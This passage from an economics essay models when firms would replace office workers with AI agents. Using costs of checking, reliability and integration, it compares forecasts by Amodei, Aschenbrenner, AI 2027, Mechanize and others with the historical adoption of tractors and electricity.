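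| Change (illustrative) | Saving per task | Adoption threshold (tasks a year) | Firms for which the agent pays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.00 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Running cost falls tenfold | $16.80 | 17,900 | 11 |
| Rejections, missed errors and checking cost all halve | $28.50 | 10,500 | 19 |
| A vendor offers the shared service | $10.00 | 1,000 | 72 |

The shared service has by far the largest effect, even though it saves less per task than the firm's own system. Most firms could adopt it as soon as they heard about it and trusted it. The curve is also much steeper when firms are similar in size. If two thirds of them were within a factor of two of the typical size, instead of a factor of five, the 10-90 lag would be 8 years.

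A small gain in reliability can also cause a sudden drop in human work. In the base case, 21.6 percent of the agent's drafts are wrong, and the checker catches most of them. Once that share falls to about 2.4 percent, checking costs as much as it saves, so the full cost per task is about $19 with or without the check. But a checked task still takes about $11 of a person's time, while an unchecked one takes none. A slightly better agent would save the firm only a few cents more per task, yet could lead it to drop the remaining human work on those tasks all at once. Huang and colleagues find such abrupt switches between doing a task by hand, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one.

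Checking several steps together has a similar effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person can check the agent after each step or only at the end. Suppose there are three steps and each check costs $10. If the agent gets each step right half the time, checking and retrying each step separately costs $60 on average, while checking only the final result and starting over after each failure costs $80. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking separately costs $33 and checking only at the end costs $14. Checking only at the end becomes cheaper once the success rate per step passes about 58 percent. The firm may then give the agent even a step that a person would do more cheaply, because bringing in a person would require an extra check. The example assumes that an error in the first step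 is visible in the final result, which would not be true of a false figure copied into a well-written report.

Data on occupations fit this model. Steps done by AI tend to be adjacent, and AI does fewer of the steps in jobs where the ones suited to it are scattered. The evidence on the order of steps is indirect, however, because the researchers had a language model work it out for each occupation.

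Other models have related results for the last tasks in a job. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, workers get better at one task by doing similar ones. Automating the first few of these similar tasks changes little, because workers keep doing some of them for practice, but automating the rest has a larger effect. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* finds that gradual improvements mostly shift tasks between existing jobs, while standardized connections between machines and the surrounding work can split jobs abruptly.

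Even if each firm switches suddenly, the national total could still rise smoothly, because firms have different costs and would normally switch at different times. AI agents may be an exception because many firms rent the same few models. A new version that is reliable enough to work unchecked would reach all of those firms on the same day, though the ones that lose the least from an error would still switch first.

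### What the model leaves out

The model holds wages fixed, but they might fall if many firms replaced people. If labor became 20 percent cheaper, the person's cost would drop to $40 and the agent's full cost to $31, because people do the checking and redoing. The saving per task would fall from $15 to $9, and the small firm would need almost seven years instead of four to recover its integration cost. Li and colleagues also hold wages and output fixed, and Banerjee and colleagues leave out effects on wages and the creation of new tasks. They also take the number of times a firm uses an AI system as given, so their model can't show when a firm would invest in one.

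New firms could shorten the delay. Like a new cotton mill that used electricity from the start, a firm that starts with agents has no old process to reorganize and no staff to let go, so its integration cost could be far below $600,000. Existing firms might then lose customers to these new firms before replacing any workers.

Demand could grow as well. The team of ten that needs only 5.4 people would keep everyone if lower prices brought in 86 percent more work. That much growth is unlikely for a company's own bookkeeping but quite possible for software or legal advice.

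Regulation could slow adoption by requiring a qualified person to sign every set of accounts, which would keep the $10 check in place however reliable the agent became. It could also speed adoption by settling who pays for an agent's errors, which might make it possible to insure against the $2,000 loss that makes the person cheaper.

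## Forecasts that expect replacement to follow cost parity

In the worked model, a typical firm installs an agent about 14 years after the agent's running cost falls below a worker's pay. Some well-known forecasts have AI taking over a large part of office work in five years or less. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil lists the pace of diffusion among the unknowns that make such forecasts differ so sharply. Few forecasters assume that employers will replace workers as soon as AI is cheaper. Several predict only when a capable machine will exist, not when employers will have replaced people with it.

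### Half of entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most quoted forecast about jobs. In May 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. That range runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

In a January 2026 essay, summarized in Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei agreed that many large companies move cautiously and that this gives people more time. But he expected startups to help slow companies use AI and to replace those that still held back, so whole firms might disappear before individual jobs did.

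Amodei's emphasis has changed more than once. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and produce about ten times as much. For everyone to keep their job in this example, customers would have to buy ten times as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that he immediately cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause serious disruption. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic wrote that it could not say how much displacement to expect.

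Early evidence does not suggest that a jobs crisis is starting. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, and he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. But *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory also saw weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

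With a labor force of about 170 million, reaching 10 percent unemployment by May 2030 would take about 10 million more unemployed people, or 2.5 million a year. Farm employment fell by about 2.5 million over the entire 1950s, when the labor force was less than half as large. Most of the workers who left farms found other jobs, so AI would have to displace more than 10 million people to add 10 million to the unemployed.

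The forecast about entry-level jobs is easier to believe because people don't stay in them for long. If a typical analyst is promoted or leaves after three years, a firm that halves its hiring will have half as many junior analysts three years later without laying anyone off. The payroll study described earlier found a relative fall of 13 percent in the most exposed occupations by mid-2025, far less than half, but employers could halve these jobs without the slow process of dismissing experienced staff.

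Amodei also intends his warnings to change what happens. According to Fortune (2026), he said he wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to adapt, and he proposed incentives to slow displacement. If governments adopted them, his forecast could turn out wrong partly because of his warnings.

### Dates for a capable machine

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to do essentially every job that people can do remotely. He expected a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that reads a company's documents, joins its video calls and works alone on projects for weeks. He argued that companies have to change their routines a great deal to use weaker models, so they might still be struggling with those when the drop-in worker arrived. Because it would fit in much more easily, the economic value of AI would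 then jump.

One part of this forecast is roughly on schedule. Aschenbrenner thought models had to progress from tasks that take a person a few minutes to tasks that take weeks, and the best models can now finish test tasks that take a person about a work week. Giving agents the knowledge they need about a company has been harder. Uber had to connect its agents to data from more than 30 internal systems, far more than a new employee needs on the first day.

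Employers who expect the sonic boom have a reason to wait for it, just as farmers who expected a better tractor next year had a reason to delay buying one. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore not strong evidence against the forecast. But even after the Farmall gave corn growers a tractor that could finally weed, corn counties did not catch up with wheat counties in tractor adoption until 1940, partly because of the Depression.

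Aschenbrenner acknowledged that regulation or public choice could slow adoption in medicine and law. His main conclusion, that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research, requires only that AI companies use the new agents themselves.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors, also focuses on AI companies, where agents automate programming and then AI research during 2027. For late 2026, it describes AI taking some jobs and creating others, with turmoil in the market for junior programmers. That was a fairly good prediction, though AI is probably not the only reason young programmers now find it harder to get hired.

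The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows the dates moving later during 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported one revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasters later estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

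By their definition, an automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this milestone with every engineer still employed. Similarly, a corn farmer in 1930 might have given up his horses before his tractor if forced to choose, but he still needed both.

Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025, aims to automate all work. It describes its potential market as the whole wage bill, about $18 trillion a year in the United States, and argues that competition will make full automation inevitable. Yet one of its founders, Ege Erdil, said in April 2025 that he did not expect AI to be able to do every remote job until around 2045. Most of the delay he expects is in developing AI that can do the work, rather than in employers adopting it.

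### Models in which a task changes hands at once

Economists have built models of automation that are often read as forecasts. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, links the share of tasks that AI can do to *effective compute*, the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In simplified notation, while automation is under way the share is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 + log₁₀(*C* / *T*) / *g*).

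Here *f*₀ is the share already automated, *C* is effective compute, *T* is the amount needed to automate everything, and *g* is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute from the start of rapid automation to its end. If *g* is 5 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI becomes able to do a fifth of the remaining tasks in the first year and all of them after five years.

The model includes some delays. For example, expanding the supply of chips and data centers quickly costs extra, and users can add uncertainty about how far automation will go. But a single planner decides where the economy uses AI, so the model leaves out firms' old routines and managers' distrust of agents. By default, workers move from automated tasks to others without delay. The paper acknowledges that this could make the economic change it estimates relatively fast, and offers the opposite extreme, in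 which displaced workers never find another task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, studied how automation would affect wages. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, AI can do all tasks below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. As soon as it exceeds a task's complexity, firms can use machines or people interchangeably for that task.

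Wages can collapse before AI can do everything. People displaced from automated tasks crowd into the remaining ones until those tasks have too many workers, and some then have to compete directly with machines. This happens when the automated share reaches *k* / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the amount of capital per worker. Korinek and Suh start with *k* at 4.6 and 61 percent of tasks automated. If capital per worker stayed at that level, wages would reach their lowest point once machines could do 82 percent of tasks.

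In one of the paper's scenarios, AI can do every task within 20 years, and in another within five, matching the ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which would be 2027 counting from the paper's publication. In a third scenario, rapid automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make labor scarce again.

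These are calculations of what would follow from a given pace of automation, so they can't fail in the way a forecast can. Korinek and Suh also consider societies that choose to keep some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, and find that wages could keep rising if there were enough of these jobs. But in their model, firms are ready to use a machine as soon as it can do a task. If firms need another ten years to get ready, the effects on workers in a five-year scenario would take much longer than five years to arrive.

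### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, used horses in an essay to argue that steady progress can lead to sudden replacement. According to the essay, as quoted in Conffab's *Horses* (2025), engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years after 1700, and for a long time horses were unaffected. Then 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

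The number of farm horses and mules fell more slowly than Jones says. *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, an essay on the history of farm work, puts the number at nearly 20 million in 1930 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. A 90 percent fall by 1950 would have left about 2 million. But 54 percent of roughly 5.4 million farms still had horses or mules in 1950, so there were at least 2.9 million animals. Breeding had also collapsed in the early 1920s, well before the date Jones gives for the start of the decline.

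Jones is still right that the number of workers a machine replaces doesn't have to rise in proportion to its quality. Engines that improve by 20 percent a decade are only 44 percent better after 20 years, but that can be enough to overtake the horse if they were already close to matching it. The long wait before that is weaker evidence of steady progress toward a threshold, because early steam engines were never close to doing farm work. Steam tractors weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost far too much for a small farm, so farmers needed a different kind of engine.

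The essay also gives a faster example, from Anthropic's own offices. AI began answering large numbers of employees' technical questions in late 2024, and by early 2025 it was answering more of them than people were. Employees could try the AI without waiting for a new system, and could often tell whether an answer worked. But the chart counts only questions, and answering fewer of them doesn't mean a colleague has lost their job.

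AI agents avoid several of the delays that held back earlier machines. Tractors needed new implements, and factories needed a new layout to get the most from electric motors. An agent can use the bookkeeper's existing invoicing program, which removes much of the need for complementary physical investment. But the agent may lack the bookkeeper's knowledge of which customers always pay late and which manager can approve an exception. AT&T had a similar problem when it automated the work of its telephone operators.

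Copying a model costs almost nothing, and small firms can rent agents by the task, which removes most of the delay that came from small scale or lack of credit. But running the copies takes chips, so if millions of firms want agents at once, they could face higher prices or limits on use until developers build more data centers.

Improvements to AI models can reach every customer almost immediately. A farmer who bought a Fordson tractor in 1922 couldn't update it to weed corn, but an office can switch to a better AI model without throwing anything away. Being able to switch this easily removes most of the delay caused by old equipment and much of the reason to wait for the next version. Firms still have to test each new model on their own work.

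The biggest saving might come from agents doing the integration work. If they cut its cost by 80 percent, the adoption threshold in the worked model would drop from 20,000 tasks a year to 4,000. Agents already submit most of the code changes at Uber, so a cut like this is quite plausible for connecting databases and writing software. But agents can't decide for a firm who may see its payroll or who is responsible for a wrong payment. Those decisions may take an afternoon in a small firm and a year in a bank.

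New firms can also start without old routines, as the later cotton mills did with electricity. This supports Amodei's expectation that startups could get around slow companies, but the startups must first win customers. If they took 3 percent of the established firms' remaining customers each year, they would need about 23 years to take half, compared with about three years at 20 percent. The higher rate seems more plausible for online customer support than for hospitals.

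Despite these advantages, employers still have to check an agent's answers for errors and find someone to do the parts of the job it can't do. Checking and residual tasks are therefore the historical causes of delay most likely to remain.

### Whether technologies now spread faster

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries began using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies generally arrived sooner. Part of that difference could come from the data, since records that end in 2003 can't show a 45-year wait for a technology invented in 1980.

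This measure also differs from the 10-90 lag because it counts the years before a country starts using a technology, not the years before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first used new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. A technology can therefore reach a country quickly without spreading quickly there.

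Within the United States, how fast a technology spreads seems to depend more on how easily it fits into existing work than on when it was introduced. Hybrid corn spread faster in the 1930s than most later technologies did, and the tomato harvester took over the tomato harvest in a few years while AT&T was still replacing its telephone operators. An AI agent that fits easily into an office could spread as fast as hybrid corn, but the general trend toward shorter adoption lags is weak evidence that it will.

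Consumers have taken up AI quickly. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it became widely available. But most of the AI users used it only occasionally, and anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free.

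Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, explains why agents may not spread this fast. A worker can experiment with a chatbot alone, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers needs information from several departments and permission to commit the company. The suppliers also have to accept its offers. Fast consumer uptake may still help agents spread, because managers and staff already know how to give an AI instructions, but it is a poor measure of how soon a firm can do without people.

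### What the skeptics expected, and what has changed

Bryan argues from the history of tractors and electricity. A farmer in 1885 could easily have predicted electric lights in the kitchen and a faster trip to market. Tractors and electric water pumps mattered much more for farming, but they required further inventions, local dealers, mechanics and power lines. Bryan expects the most valuable uses of agents to lag behind their abilities in the same way, perhaps by many years.

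Better agents do little to weaken this argument. Bryan assumes for the sake of argument that agents already understand instructions and try to follow them, and he thinks the hardest problems lie in dealing with other people, firms and regulators. But his reasoning applies more to getting the full benefits of AI than to replacing workers. An office that replaces a bookkeeper and leaves everything else unchanged is more like the Taftville mill, which put motors in its basement and kept its old shafts. Such an office forgoes the largest gains but can make the change sooner.

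In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades. They expected people and organizations to change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. For software, evidence from 2026 weakens part of this argument. Within a year, the company that He and colleagues studied doubled its developers' code changes, and people reviewed a smaller share of them. So an organization can reorganize quickly when its managers insist, and may respond to extra AI output by supervising each piece less. But Waymo's freeway suspension fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous work will change more slowly.

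The lowest well-known estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of work and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of that within the decade, or 4.6 percent of all work. In that work, AI would save about 27 percent of labor costs, which make up roughly half of total costs.

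The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, in which each firm pays for its own system. It now looks too low because most firms rent language models instead. Using the same study's 88 percent for a system shared by the whole country raises Acemoglu's estimated productivity gain to about 2.5 percent. His figure for savings also comes from experiments with chatbots much weaker than today's agents. His method may still be useful, but these inputs no longer describe the agents that firms can rent. Because his result measures productivity, it also would not rule out many firms replacing workers for a small saving.

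*What steam power and generative AI have in common* similarly argues that AI is still too expensive and unreliable to disrupt office work without further inventions. It cites productivity gains of 20 to 25 percent on particular tasks, compared with about 300 percent for farm labor between 1930 and 1960. Agents that can finish a week-long programming task may be one such invention, but the objection about reliability still applies to work in which hidden errors are expensive.

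### How much delay each forecast leaves out

A delay of months is realistic when an employer can rent a finished service, mistakes are cheap, and the firm needs only to stop hiring. Connecting an agent to a firm's own records and learning when to trust it is more likely to take years. Decades are plausible where the law requires a person, where the remaining tasks can't be separated from the rest of a job, or where each small firm would need its own system. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment on this basis:

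| Forecast or model | What it dates | Assumption that matters most | Delay it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Loss of half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 | Startups quickly get around or replace slow companies | Months where firms simply stop hiring; years elsewhere |
| Aschenbrenner | AI able to do all remote jobs by 2027 | An agent can join a firm almost as easily as a new employee | Years in most firms |
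| *AI 2027* and its updates | Automated programming and research in AI companies | AI companies can use their own agents without waiting for anyone else | Months in those companies; years elsewhere |
| Mechanize | Full automation, with no fixed date; one founder expects capable AI around 2045 | Competition forces firms to automate everything | Years, and decades for protected jobs |
| *GATE* | Depends on the user's settings | The economy uses AI wherever it pays, without separate firms having to reorganize | Years |
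| Korinek and Suh | AI able to do all tasks in 5 or 20 years in two scenarios | Firms can use AI for a task as soon as it is able to do it | Years, and decades for tasks kept for people |

Amodei already allows for cautious companies, so the delay in his row is what remains after that allowance. For Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*, the last column covers the time after their predictions come true. Their predictions about AI could therefore be right even if the delay is long, but they would be a poor guide to when an accountant in an ordinary firm might lose a job.

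The delay is most likely to be short at AI companies, because they employ the people who build the agents, do much of their work in code and can change their own rules. But even at OpenAI, agents fail at many of the tasks that staff give them. When agents free engineers from routine work, AI companies can also make good use of those engineers in developing the next model.

Public policy could lengthen some of these delays. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes incentives for firms that keep workers and move them to other jobs, and suggests that governments consider the pace of AI's rollout if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor. Most of the forecasts leave out such measures, although faster replacement would put more pressure on governments to adopt them.
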